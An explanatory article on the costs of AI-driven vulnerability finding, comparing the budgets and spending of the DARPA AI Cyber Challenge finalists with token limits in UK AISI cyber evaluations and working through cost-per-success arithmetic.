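# Inference budgets and cost per vulnerability: engineered bug-finding systems compared with AI cyber evaluations

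## What is an inference budget, and how is AI hacking ability tested?

An inference budget is the most text, working steps, time or money that a language model may use on a task, as set by the people running it. In computer security, these budgets vary widely. Seven teams reached the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition in which the US defence research agency DARPA had automated systems search software for security flaws. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of that competition, reports that each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language-model credits. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, let models use up to 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) on one hacking exercise. The average run cost about $10, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in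 AI cyber tasks*.

Each team's $135,000 had to cover 53 codebases or code changes and last about 143 hours, while the $10 paid for one attempt at one exercise. The ratio between the two sums therefore means little until both are put on the same scale, which requires some knowledge of how such a run works.

### One bug hunt, step by step

Suppose a small program for converting image files has a flaw in its code that makes it crash on a certain kind of malformed file. Someone gives a language model the source code and asks for a file that triggers the crash.

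A language model by itself only takes in text and returns text, so it cannot open a file or start a program. A scaffold is ordinary software that passes instructions to the model, carries out the commands the model writes, and feeds the results back as more text. Together, the model and its scaffold form an agent, which uses tools to act in a computer environment over many steps.

The agent lists the program's files in its first step. A step, or turn, is one cycle of reading the situation, acting and receiving the result. Over the next dozen steps, the agent opens the files that deal with image headers and finds code that looks careless. It writes a test image and runs the program, but it doesn't crash because an earlier check rejects the image. The agent reads that check, changes the image and tries again. The program crashes at step 40. The image is now a proof of vulnerability, an input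 that makes the program fail in a way that shows the flaw is real.

An attempt runs from the fresh start to the crash, or to the run's limit if there is no crash, in which case the attempt has failed. A model's output is partly random, so a second attempt at the same task may take a different route and cost a different amount. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, had eight models each try 500 software repair tasks four times. The most expensive of the four runs typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens.

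Tokens are the usual measure of this work. By the rule of thumb in OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, one token is about three quarters of an English word. A model receives input tokens and generates output tokens. Many models also reason at length before they give a visible answer, and OpenAI counts and bills that hidden reasoning as output.

### Why a long run rereads its own history

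The model retains nothing from one step to the next, so at every step the scaffold must resend the instructions and every earlier command and result. In a 40-step run, the model therefore reads the first step's file listing 39 times.

The arithmetic is simple, and *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026), a paper on turning a textbook into formal mathematics, sets it out. If each of *T* steps adds *m* tokens to the history, the model processes *m* tokens at the first step, 2*m* at the next, and so on up to *Tm*. The total is

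*m* × (1 + 2 + … + *T*) = *m* × *T*(*T* + 1) / 2.

If each step of the image hunt adds 1,000 tokens, the history is 40,000 tokens long after 40 steps, but the model has processed 820,000 tokens in total. After 80 steps, the history is twice as long, but the total is 3.24 million, almost four times as much.

Logs from real work show the same imbalance. In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) examined ten weeks of one engineer's use of a coding agent, nearly a billion tokens in all. Rereading made up 94.8% of them, and the models read about 260 old tokens for each token they wrote. *TokTier* (2026) analyses a larger log from 43 developers, with 54.9 billion input tokens and 187 million output tokens, a ratio close to 300 to one. Both logs come from software development, so the exact ratio for a hacking agent may differ, but the mechanism is the same.

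Rereading would be very expensive if every token were charged at full price. Most of the expense of processing an input token comes from the calculations the model makes when it first reads it, and a provider can store the results. When the next request begins with the same text, the model uses the stored results instead of repeating the calculations. Vartziotis and colleagues compare this to rereading one's notes, which is less work than a first reading but still some work. Providers call this prompt caching and pass on part of the saving. Mistral's *Prompt caching* gives the price of cached input as 10% of the ordinary input price. The ratio is the same for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *프롬프트 캐싱* ("Prompt caching"), a comparison of providers' prices, lists its price per million tokens as $10 for fresh input, $1 for cached input and $50 for output.

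At those prices, the input for the 40-step hunt would cost $8.20 without caching. With caching, the 40,000 new tokens would cost 40 cents and the 780,000 reread tokens 78 cents, for a total of $1.18 before any storage fee. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), which draws on a company's records, reports a similar reduction from caching, 88.6%. Even so, when Bai and colleagues broke down the bill for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cached input was the largest item in every phase of the work.

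*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, counts input, output and reasoning tokens towards the budget. An agent with a budget of 50 million tokens can therefore write far fewer than 50 million. If it wrote in the same proportion as the models in the engineer's log, it would produce about 180,000 tokens, or some 135,000 words, and use nearly all the rest on rereading.

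A long run is also limited by the model's context window, the most text it can work with in one request, which spending more does not extend. To continue past this limit, a scaffold can use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the run with a summary. In McFadyen and colleagues' main experiment, this happened whenever the running history passed 130,000 tokens. The summary makes later steps cheaper, though it may leave out a detail that turns out to matter. Compaction also adds a cost, because stored results can be reused only while the text before them stays the same. *Context Has a Price* (2026) explains that after a change to an earlier part of the prompt, everything from that point on is billed at the uncached rate again.

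### Systems that hunt for flaws, and tests that measure models

The entries in the AI Cyber Challenge were cyber reasoning systems, which find and repair software vulnerabilities without human help. The organisers sent them challenge projects, each a codebase or a change to one, to analyse within a deadline. A system earned points for proofs of vulnerability and more points for working repairs, and earlier submissions earned more. Teams could combine models and conventional tools as they liked, because the scoring was based on the flaws the whole system found and fixed.

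Much of that assembly was older than language models. Fuzzing means running a program on many generated inputs to find one that makes it fail. It needs a lot of processor time but no understanding of the code, and it tends to stall where a program accepts only input of a particular form. Models can help with this, and Zhang and colleagues found that six of the seven finalists had models write starting inputs for their fuzzers. Five also built agents that read code and tried to write a proof of vulnerability directly, much as in the image hunt. Even the agents' failed inputs were useful in those five systems, because a fuzzer could take an input that nearly worked and vary it until the program failed.

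Evaluators, by contrast, want to measure how capable a model is and compare it with earlier models. They also have to pay for several attempts at each of many tasks. AISI says that limits on tokens, steps, time or spending keep evaluations affordable and comparable. In one series of tests, it gives every model a simple scaffold and limits it to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* states that this setup understates what the models can do.

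Many of the tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, self-contained hacking problems that the agent solves by obtaining a hidden string, the flag. A program can check the flag instantly, so nobody has to judge whether the attack worked. AISI's own set of short tasks ranges from exercises for people with a technical background but little security experience to ones that require ten or more years in the field, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

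A cyber range is a larger test that simulates a network in which an attack takes many linked stages. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. An agent has to use what it learns in one part of the network in another part, and backtrack when a route fails, which short exercises seldom require.

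Ranges are still easier than real targets in some ways. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, does not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contains an attack route that its builders deliberately included. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a newer range with stronger security controls and no deliberately included route. The two models in the title solved it in every completed run.

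The two settings overlap somewhat, since the competition was itself a test and its organisers had planted most of the flaws. But it tested whole systems, and failed searches mattered less. If nine of a system's searches find nothing and the tenth finds a serious flaw, the nine failures cost money and little else, whereas an evaluation would count them in the score.

### Three ways to spend more

Suppose the image hunt reaches its limit without finding a crash and there is money left. The simplest way to use it is to extend the run, since the agent keeps what it has learnt and can recover from a wrong turn. But the agent rereads a longer history at every further step, and it may be stuck. Bai and colleagues found that success on a given task stopped improving beyond runs of moderate cost, and that agents in the most expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files far more often.

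The money could also pay for more attempts, one after another or in parallel. Each attempt starts with an empty history, so without compaction, ten separate runs of 40 steps process 8.2 million tokens, while a single run of 400 steps processes about 80 million. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Ten attempts therefore raise a 10% chance of success to 65%, but they don't help if the chance per attempt is zero.

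Repeated attempts suit hacking because success is easy to recognise, such as when a program crashes or a flag appears. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) makes this point and adds that the target must allow a fresh start. A test environment allows this, but a live network may keep the effects of the agent's first attempt.

The remaining possibility is to add more software around the model, such as fuzzers, code-analysis tools, or teams of agents that divide the work and check one another. Token counts measure this cost poorly because a fuzzer uses processor time, and cloud computing was the larger part of each finalist's allowance. Other costs come before the run begins, when engineers design and improve the scaffold.

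The chance of success can depend as much on how an inference budget is divided as on its size. On a puzzle about packing shapes, *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared several ways to use 100 million tokens, and three medium-length sessions did better than one long session or ten short ones. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a small model a budget of 100 agents on 12 long tasks, some of which involved developing exploits. On ten of the tasks, ten teams of ten beat 100 agents working alone. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. Neither result gives a general rule for dividing a budget.

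When a run ends at an evaluation's fixed limit, the model may have lacked the skill to finish the task or only the budget. With a limit of 700,000 tokens, the image hunt would have ended at step 37, three steps before the crash. It would have been scored as a failure, just like a run by an agent that had misread the code at the outset and would never have found the flaw. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a failure may only mean that the budget ran out, and AISI's *More compute, more capability* makes the same point about long tasks in particular. Bai and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume that the budget was the cause, since models generally used more tokens on the tasks that all of them failed than on those that all of them solved.

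## What did the AI Cyber Challenge finalists spend, and on what?

Zhang and colleagues report that no team in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge used up either its $85,000 cloud allowance or its $50,000 in model credits, so running out of overall budget cannot explain why a system missed a flaw. Theori (2025), which finished third, notes that spending did not count toward the score, so teams gained nothing by saving money. Each team could spend wherever it expected to gain points, and the seven totals ranged from $7,800 to $103,300. Those totals reflect breakdowns as well as choices, since several systems stopped working partway through.

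### The rules of the final

DARPA announced the results in August 2025. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025), the technical report of the winning Team Atlanta, gives 26 June as the date of the scored round. Over about 143 hours, the organisers sent out projects in batches, with up to eight open at once. A system had 6 hours to examine a code change and 12 hours for a full codebase. Of the 53 projects, 48 counted towards the score, made up of 32 code changes and 16 full codebases. The time limits for these 48 add up to 384 hours, so on average fewer than three scored projects were open at once.

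The codebases ran from 16,000 lines to 4.9 million. Each scored project came with between one and 55 harnesses, and the five unscored projects had none. A harness is a small program that passes an input to one part of the codebase, so that a fuzzer or an agent can test that part. The number of harnesses affects cost because each one has to be run separately, often in several versions that detect different kinds of error. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu et al., 2025), by the fourth-placed team of the same name, gives the example of a project with 17 harnesses in three versions each, which makes more than 50 programs to run.

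Accounts of the final differ on the number of projects. The best-supported figure is 53, given by Zhang and colleagues, who worked from the official competition database. It also appears on the slides of the programme's manager, Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge*. Kim and colleagues count 55, with one more code change and one more full codebase than Zhang and colleagues. Sheng and colleagues count 60, as does lkmidas (2025) in *Two-year Recap*, a memoir by a core member of the team 42-b3yond-6ug.

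Teams earned two points for a proof of vulnerability, six for a correct repair, and one for a correct verdict on an alert from a code-analysis tool. These values fell steadily to half by the deadline, so a proof submitted three hours into a six-hour window earned 1.5 points. Teams could also link a proof to the matching repair or alert, gaining up to seven points if the link was right and losing up to seven if it was wrong. Mistakes reduced the score for the whole project, though only slightly at first. A team with half its submissions correct lost 6%, and one with 40% correct lost 13%. These rules favoured systems that worked on many things at once and submitted early, even if that cost more.

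### Seven bills

The spending figures below come from Zhang and colleagues and are in thousands of dollars. The last column comes from Kim and colleagues.

| Team | Cloud | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | All models | Total | Score | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 73.9 | 6.6 | 20.0 | 2.8 | 29.4 | 103.3 | 392.8 | 43 |
| Trail of Bits | 18.5 | 0.6 | 20.6 | – | 21.1 | 39.6 | 219.4 | 28 |
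| Theori | 20.3 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 0.2 | 11.5 | 31.8 | 210.7 | 34 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 63.2 | 3.1 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 12.2 | 75.4 | 153.7 | 28 |
| Shellphish | 54.9 | 0.4 | 2.6 | – | 2.9 | 57.8 | 135.9 | 28 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 38.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | – | 1.1 | 39.8 | 105.0 | 41 |
| Lacrosse | 7.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | <0.1 | 0.6 | 7.8 | 9.6 | 1 |

Together the teams spent about $355,500, or 38% of the $945,000 available to them. Carney's slides give a total of $359,000. Nearly all of the difference is in model spending, which is $82,000 in the slides and $78,800 in the table. Cloud spending is about $277,000 in both. DARPA also published an average of about $152 per competition task.

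Six of the seven teams spent more on cloud computing than on model calls; the exception was Trail of Bits, a security company. 42-b3yond-6ug had the highest ratio, spending 35 times as much on cloud computing as on models. Much of the cloud money paid for fuzzing, which every team ran in parallel on many processors. But the same machines also compiled the projects, analysed their code and tested repairs, so the cloud totals overstate spending on fuzzing. In the Fuzzing Brain team's rehearsals, for example, models found nearly all the proofs of vulnerability and conventional fuzzing found only one or two, yet the team spent five times as much on cloud computing as on models in the final. Each repair it attempted required a full rebuild of the project, which often took minutes.

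Kim and colleagues present the counts in the vulnerabilities column as shares of 70 planted flaws, the number DARPA first announced. An editor's note in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) corrects that number to 63. The seven systems together found 54 of these and repaired 43. Dividing a team's count by 63 would still be misleading, because the counts appear to include flaws that nobody planted. For example, six of Fuzzing Brain's 28 were previously unknown, according to Sheng and colleagues. DARPA reported 18 previously unknown flaws across all teams in August 2025, while disclosure to the software's maintainers was still under way. Zhang and colleagues, writing later, count 25.

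Kim and colleagues also list each team's model calls and tokens. The last column here is each team's model bill divided by its input and output tokens combined.

| Team | Model calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 696,500 | 4.09 billion | 642 million | $6.20 |
| Trail of Bits | 613,900 | 12.83 billion | 402 million | $1.60 |
| Theori | 187,600 | 2.09 billion | 113 million | $5.20 |
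| Fuzzing Brain | 122,900 | 416 million | 85 million | $24 |
| Shellphish | 301,000 | 4.69 billion | 205 million | $0.60 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 37,500 | 97 million | 74 million | $6.40 |
| Lacrosse | 70,700 | 246 million | 10 million | $2.50 |

The finalists paid very different average prices per token. Shellphish, a university team, processed slightly more tokens than Team Atlanta for a tenth of the money. Fuzzing Brain paid about 40 times as much per token as Shellphish, partly because output tokens, which are more expensive, made up 17% of its total but only 4% of Shellphish's. Model choice and caching probably account for much of the rest.

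The finalists' systems also reread far less than the coding agents that logged 260 or more tokens read for each one written. In the final, Trail of Bits had the highest ratio, 32 to one, and 42-b3yond-6ug had the lowest, 1.3 to one. This suggests that the finalists used models mostly for short exchanges and seldom for runs of hundreds of steps.

### How Team Atlanta divided its money

Team Atlanta aimed to use its whole allowance and came closest to doing so. It set aside 20% of its cloud budget, or $17,000, for the costs of keeping the system running for up to ten days, such as networking, storage, monitoring and special hardware. It allotted the remaining $68,000 to the projects, about $1,200 each.

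The team expected this to pay for about 1,500 processor cores on each full codebase and 3,000 on each code change. Code changes had half as much time, so each task of either kind would get 18,000 core-hours, or about two years of work for a single core. The limit was the team's budget, since its quota of 57,500 cores was more than twice what eight code changes would need at once.

The team divided the $50,000 in model credits among five modules:

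- Atlantis-Multilang, which looked for flaws in both C and Java code, had $18,563.
- Atlantis-C and Atlantis-Java, which each specialised in one language, had $9,281 each.
- Atlantis-Patch, which wrote repairs, had $12,375.
- Atlantis-SARIF, which judged alerts from code-analysis tools, had $500.

When a project arrived, the system started a manager program for it. The manager compiled the code, identified the harnesses and calculated the project's budget from the money left and the number of projects still to come. It then assigned three 64-core machines to itself, Atlantis-SARIF and some shared tools, and five 32-core machines to repair, each with one repair agent. In total, it assigned 352 cores before any search for flaws began.

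The manager split the remaining computing power equally between Atlantis-Multilang and the module for the project's language. Atlantis-C could use up to 15 machines regardless of the number of harnesses, while the other two modules received machines according to the money available per harness. Each module had its own access key for the models, with a spending limit so it could not use up another module's share. Any budget left over from one project went to later projects.

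The finalists were constrained by model providers' limits on tokens per minute as well as by money. Anthropic's standard limits of 200,000 input tokens and 80,000 output tokens were too low for working on several projects at once, so the organisers negotiated higher ones. For Claude Sonnet 4, these were 1.5 million input tokens and 275,000 output tokens. Team Atlanta added its own caps to stop any one module from using the whole allowance. On Sonnet 4, Atlantis-Multilang could use 1.125 million tokens a minute, Atlantis-C and Atlantis-Java 375,000 each, and Atlantis-Patch 300,000. On the larger Claude Opus 4, Atlantis-C and Atlantis-Java had the highest caps.

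Rate limits also caused trouble for other teams. According to lkmidas, 42-b3yond-6ug started hitting them in the second rehearsal and had to restrict how many copies of its model-based components ran at once.

The actual bill differed from Team Atlanta's plan, mostly in the money for models.

| | Planned | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud computing | $85,000 | $73,900 |
| Anthropic models | $21,933 | $20,000 |
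| OpenAI models | $20,052 | $6,600 |
| Google models | $7,940 | $2,800 |
| xAI models | $75 | under $100 |
| All models | $50,000 | $29,400 |

Spending on Anthropic's models reached 91% of the planned amount, while spending on OpenAI's and Google's reached only about a third. Soon after the final, the team did not yet know this. Team Atlanta's *Atlantis Infrastructure* notes that the organisers had named three OpenAI models, o4-mini, GPT-4o and o3, as the ones the team used most, but that this ranking counted requests, not dollars. Zhang and colleagues' figures show that two-thirds of the model money went to Anthropic, so the number of requests was a poor guide to spending. The breakdown by module is only a plan, so it does not show how much the team actually spent on finding flaws compared with repairing them.

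### Other ways to spend

Trail of Bits spent slightly more than Team Atlanta on Anthropic's models and a quarter as much on cloud computing. Its engineers broke the work into small, well-defined tasks in a fixed order and used models only where conventional tools fell short. They avoided the most expensive reasoning models because they believed mid-tier ones would suffice for tasks of that size. Prompts were long, averaging about 21,000 tokens per call, but each token was cheap. Trail of Bits (2025) mentions "over 100,000 LLM requests", which is true but far below the 613,900 that Kim and colleagues report.

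Theori spent about half as much on models as Trail of Bits, although its system relied on them from the start. A conventional code analyser and several model-based readers first reported possible flaws, sometimes tens of thousands of them. About 99.9% of the conventional analyser's reports were false alarms, so a model screened all the reports for about a tenth of a cent each. It answered "likely" or "unlikely" for each report, and the system used the probability of that word as a score. An agent that could browse the source code then examined the best-scoring fifth at about 50 cents each, or as many as a spending cap for the task allowed.

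With 10,000 reports, the scoring would cost $10 and the closer examination at most $1,000. Examining every report would cost $5,000.

For each report that survived, three models tried to write a proof at the same time, and the system stopped the others when one succeeded. It also began work on a repair without waiting for the proof. Theori chose both measures to save time, knowing that they would cost more. Theori's *aixcc afc archive*, which contains the system's code, warns that the system can "easily spend $1,000 or more in under an hour". Over the whole final, it spent an average of only about $80 an hour on models, though its scoring had levelled off well before the end.

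42-b3yond-6ug's system found 41 vulnerabilities, only two fewer than Team Atlanta's, with $1,100 of model calls. It was built around three kinds of fuzzer on 32-core machines. Models wrote starting inputs for the fuzzers, drafted repairs and helped to judge alerts. The team had also collected inputs from past public vulnerabilities and sorted them by file type, so that the fuzzers would have starting inputs even for an unfamiliar project.

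This result does not mean that the other teams wasted their model credits. Zhang and colleagues later found that fuzzing alone could reach many of the planted flaws in C code, and a repair earned three times as many points as a proof. The team finished sixth, mainly because a bug in its submission software lost it most of its repair points. lkmidas writes that its members had doubted whether a system led by models could work, and that the other teams' designs proved them wrong.

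In one rehearsal round, Fuzzing Brain ran out of OpenAI credits. The team later found that a substantial part had gone to harnesses from which no input could reach the vulnerable code, so they could never have produced a proof. For the final, the team therefore limited the model-based search on each machine to 60 minutes, or 45 if another machine had already found a proof in the same project. It also stopped testing for some kinds of error, accepting that it might miss flaws as a result. The time limits were a smaller sacrifice, because most of the system's successes in rehearsal had come within the first 30 minutes.

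Shellphish's model bill of $2,900 is harder to interpret because it may be low partly by accident. Shellphish's own review of the final, as Zhang and colleagues report, lists a wrongly configured model budget among the system's faults. A sizable part of Shellphish's model budget went to a tool that used models to work out the input formats of programs, according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals*, a comparison of the systems based on interviews with the teams.

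### How many agents ran at once

Teams describe very large numbers of parallel workers, but they count different things. Theori refers to thousands of concurrent workers. In its comparison, Trail of Bits attributes thousands of concurrent agents to Fuzzing Brain and 300 to 500 fuzzing agents to Lacrosse, about as many as Trail of Bits' own system had. Sheng and colleagues report about 100 virtual machines, each with 32 to 192 cores and 100 to 10,000 threads. A thread is a strand of work within a program and need not involve a language model.

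The number of model calls gives a better idea of how many model-driven agents were active. Team Atlanta's system made about 81 calls a minute over the 143 hours. Even if every call had lasted a full minute, only about 80 would have been in progress on average across all open projects. Fuzzing Brain's system submitted nothing after the fourth day, and if it made all its calls within those four days, it made about 21 a minute. Activity must have been much higher just after a batch of projects arrived, but thousands of agents cannot have been calling models continuously.

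Many of the searches were also short. In Fuzzing Brain's system, each strategy for writing a proof of a flaw gave a model up to five tries before moving to the next model, and by default the strategy stopped after 30 minutes. Once a proof existed, a single machine might run 20 to 30 repair processes for that flaw. Team Atlanta accepted at most ten repair requests for each pairing of a harness with a type of error check. A bill of tens of thousands of dollars therefore covered very many small searches, each with its own limit, and a search could end too early on a particular flaw while the team had plenty of money left.

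### Spending before the final

The $135,000 allowance covered only the scored round. For development, each team had another $100,000 in cloud computing and $150,000 in model credits, with $50,000 each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Teams could exceed the model credits if they paid the difference.

The organisers also funded three unscored rehearsals, called exhibition rounds. According to Trail of Bits' *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), teams had $30,000 to spend on two projects over 48 hours in the first round. They had the same sum for 15 projects in the second and $80,000 for 30 projects in the third. These budgets total $140,000 per team, slightly more than the budget for the final. Including the development credits, each team had $390,000 in computing and model allowances before the scored round began.

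Teams did not necessarily use all of this. Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* reports that its system found and repaired a flaw in both projects of the first rehearsal for about $1,000.

People cost far more than computing. Each finalist received $2 million to improve its system during the year before the final, according to Trail of Bits' account of the result. For seven teams, that is $14 million, or about 40 times what their systems spent in the scored round. About 15 people worked full-time on 42-b3yond-6ug's system and assembled a test set of around 80 known bugs from 40 projects. Team Atlanta prepared more than 50 practice projects and held four rehearsals of its own in addition to the official three. Anyone who runs the published systems today can avoid most of this expense, but it was part of what the results in the final cost.

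## What does it cost to find one vulnerability?

When DARPA announced the results of the AI Cyber Challenge, it put the average cost at about $152 per competition task. Spending in the competition comes to about $935 per vulnerability found for Theori, $7,800 for Lacrosse, and $6,650 for each planted flaw that at least one team found. These figures differ because each is a different sum divided by a different count.

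### Cost per success

Cost per success is the cost of all attempts at a task, including the failed ones, divided by the number of successes. In the image hunt described earlier, a 40-step run that ended in a crash cost $1.18 in cached and fresh input. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds and the other nine run to an 80-step limit. At the same prices, each failure costs $3.96, because the agent rereads a longer history. The ten attempts cost $36.82 and produce one crash, so the cost per success is about 31 times the cost of the successful run.

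If attempts succeed with probability *p*, a successful one costs *s* and a failed one costs *f*, the expected cost per success is

*s* + *f* × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

When success is rare, failed attempts account for almost all of the cost. If one attempt in a hundred succeeded, finding the crash would cost about $393, of which the successful run would account for $1.18. A developer who reports only the $1.18 gives an accurate figure for that run, but nobody could find the crash for that amount without knowing in advance which attempt would work.

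Several other averages are easy to confuse with cost per success:

- **Cost per scan** is the price of one pass over a codebase, whatever the pass finds.
- **Cost per find** counts a flaw once for every team that found it.
- **Cost per distinct vulnerability** counts each flaw once, however many teams found it.
- **Cost per point** depends on a competition's scoring rules. Because the final rewarded repairs more than proofs, a team that repaired many flaws could look cheaper than one that found more.

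### One bill, several averages

The first table uses the totals on Carney's slides, $359,000 for everything and $82,000 for models alone. The counts of finds and correct submissions come from the competition data that Zhang and colleagues published.

| Unit | Number | Total spending per unit | Model spending per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct planted flaws found | 54 | $6,650 | $1,520 |
| Distinct flaws found, including 25 previously unknown ones | 79 | $4,540 | $1,040 |
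| Finds, summed across the teams | 203 | $1,770 | $400 |
| Correct submissions of every kind | about 430 | $830 | $190 |

The first two rows give the cost of running all seven systems and pooling their discoveries. The $1,770 figure is a better guide for a software owner, who would more likely run only one system. The teams' discoveries overlapped heavily. They made 203 finds but found at most 79 distinct flaws, so on average at least 2.5 teams found each flaw.

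The averages for individual teams vary widely. The table below divides each team's spending by its own results.

| Team | Per vulnerability found | Per correct repair | Per point | Model spending per vulnerability found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theori | $935 | $1,590 | $151 | $340 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $970 | $13,300 | $379 | $27 |
| Trail of Bits | $1,410 | $2,080 | $181 | $750 |
| Shellphish | $2,060 | $5,250 | $425 | $100 |
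| Team Atlanta | $2,400 | $3,330 | $263 | $680 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $2,690 | $5,390 | $490 | $440 |
| Lacrosse | $7,800 | $7,800 | $810 | $600 |

Theori is cheapest on every measure that includes cloud computing, but the order of the others changes. Trail of Bits comes second on cost per point, the measure it chose for its own comparison, and third on cost per vulnerability found. (Trail of Bits gives Lacrosse's cost per point as $751, from a total about $500 lower than the sum of its own two spending figures.)

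The cost per vulnerability depends heavily on which expenses are counted. 42-b3yond-6ug's system found vulnerabilities for $27 each counting only model calls, or $970 each counting the fuzzers' computers as well. Its repairs look extremely expensive because a fault in its submission software left it with only three correct ones. Lacrosse's figure of $7,800 is based on a single vulnerability, because its central scheduler ran out of memory and the system stopped working.

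None of these averages tells us the cost of finding the next vulnerability. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers filled some projects mostly with flaws that fuzzers could find, because they wanted to test repair and the handling of duplicates. Those flaws lower the averages, but the averages also include the cost of searching for nine planted flaws that no team found and of searching several codebases where the organisers had planted none, which raises them.

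### Where does the $152 come from?

Carney's slide defines a "task success" as a proof, a repair, a verdict on a code-analysis alert, or a bundle that links such submissions. A system that proves a flaw, repairs it and links the two submissions scores three task successes for one vulnerability. Counting this way makes the cost per task success much lower than the cost per vulnerability, but is not enough to bring it down to $152.

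Zhang and colleagues list each team's number of counted submissions, excluding duplicates, and the share that were correct. Multiplying the two gives 203 proofs, 99 repairs, about 38 verdicts and 91 bundles. With about 430 successes in total, the average cost is $830 per success, more than five times DARPA's figure. Even Theori, the cheapest team, spent about $420 per success.

Total spending works out to $152 per success only if there were about 2,360 successes. DARPA may have included duplicates, which could greatly raise the count, since Lacrosse's system alone produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Or DARPA may have counted only the model bill, which gives about $190 per success. That is closer but leaves out more than three-quarters of the spending. Reading "competition task" as a challenge project does not explain the $152 either, because the average team spent about $970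 on each of the 53 projects.

DARPA has described the figure in slightly different ways. Its announcement gives a cost "per competition task", while Kathleen Fisher, who directed the DARPA office responsible for the programme, spoke of "$152 per successful task" in the podcast episode DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025). ARPA-H, the US health research agency that co-sponsored the competition, repeated the announcement's wording in *AI Cyber Challenge showcases AI's Power to secure America's hospitals*. None of these sources explains how the figure was calculated, and outsiders cannot reproduce it from the public data. It is best left out of comparisons with other systems, at least until DARPA publishes its method.

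### Costs outside the bill

The $359,000 includes the searches that failed during the scored round, as a cost per success should. Most of what it leaves out is the work people did before and after the round.

The largest omission is the cost of building the systems. Dividing the $14 million in development money that DARPA (2024) promised the finalists by the 203 finds would add about $69,000 to each. That overstates the cost per find, because the teams published their systems and several kept using them. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that Fuzzing Brain's system has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 other projects. Dividing the team's $2 million share by those 62 plus its 28 finds in the final gives about $22,000 per find. The figure falls with every further discovery, although later development adds to it.

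The organisers also did preparatory work that an ordinary user would have to do or pay for. They supplied 301 harnesses for the 24 codebases in the scored projects and, where necessary, set up projects to work with OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. A company whose code has no harnesses must add the cost of writing them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that future competitions test automatic harness generation.

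The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a security organisation where Woeste works, chose the firm Ada Logics to check after the final which of the unplanned discoveries were real and report them to the software's maintainers. Ada Logics' engineers reproduced all 27 candidate issues, two more than Zhang and colleagues count, but needed several rounds of testing and consultation with the teams to do so.

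A reproducible flaw may still be of little use to maintainers. Woeste explains that code changes had since removed some of the 27, and that OSS-Fuzz had already found one. Others were not what the project regards as security problems. For example, the maintainers of Apache POI warn users to expect any type of exception when the software processes a document, so a finding that only causes an exception does not qualify. Counting only the flaws that maintainers accept therefore raises the cost per vulnerability.

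### The cost of checking reports

Triage, deciding which reports describe real flaws, can cost far more than the search. The best-known figures come from Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, published in May 2026. The company had Claude Sonnet 4.6 scan an application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan took seven hours, cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. Contrast estimated that a security engineer would need half an hour to check each finding, which at $72 an hour comes to about $128,000.

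Contrast calculated that sum rather than measuring it. The calculation assumes that an engineer checks every finding, though the company concedes that many are not worth checking. Checking only the 1,000 findings that the scanner rated high-severity would cost $36,000. Repeated reports may inflate the total further. In a separate test on a smaller application, three runs of the same kind of scan each returned 45 to 47 findings, but Contrast counted only about 35 distinct ones across all three. If the 3,560 findings contain a similar share of repeats, an engineer could dismiss many of them quickly.

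Contrast also has an interest in the result, because it sells tools that monitor running applications and the post ends by recommending more such monitoring. Still, the arithmetic holds for any scanner. If checking a report costs $36 and a share *q* of the reports is real, checking costs $36 / *q* per real vulnerability, which is $72 if half the reports are real and $3,600 if one in a hundred is. In the second case, the price of the scan hardly matters. Contrast does not state how many of the 3,560 findings were real, so its figures give a cost per scan and per finding, but not per vulnerability.

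Paying for a more careful scan can reduce the work of checking its findings. Contrast also tried specialised agents, each looking for one class of flaw, but stopped before they had covered the whole application. From the partial results, it estimated that a full scan would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in model use, or $65,000 to $150,000 including triage. The estimated total is about the same as for the simple scan, but most of it is spent on model use rather than triage.

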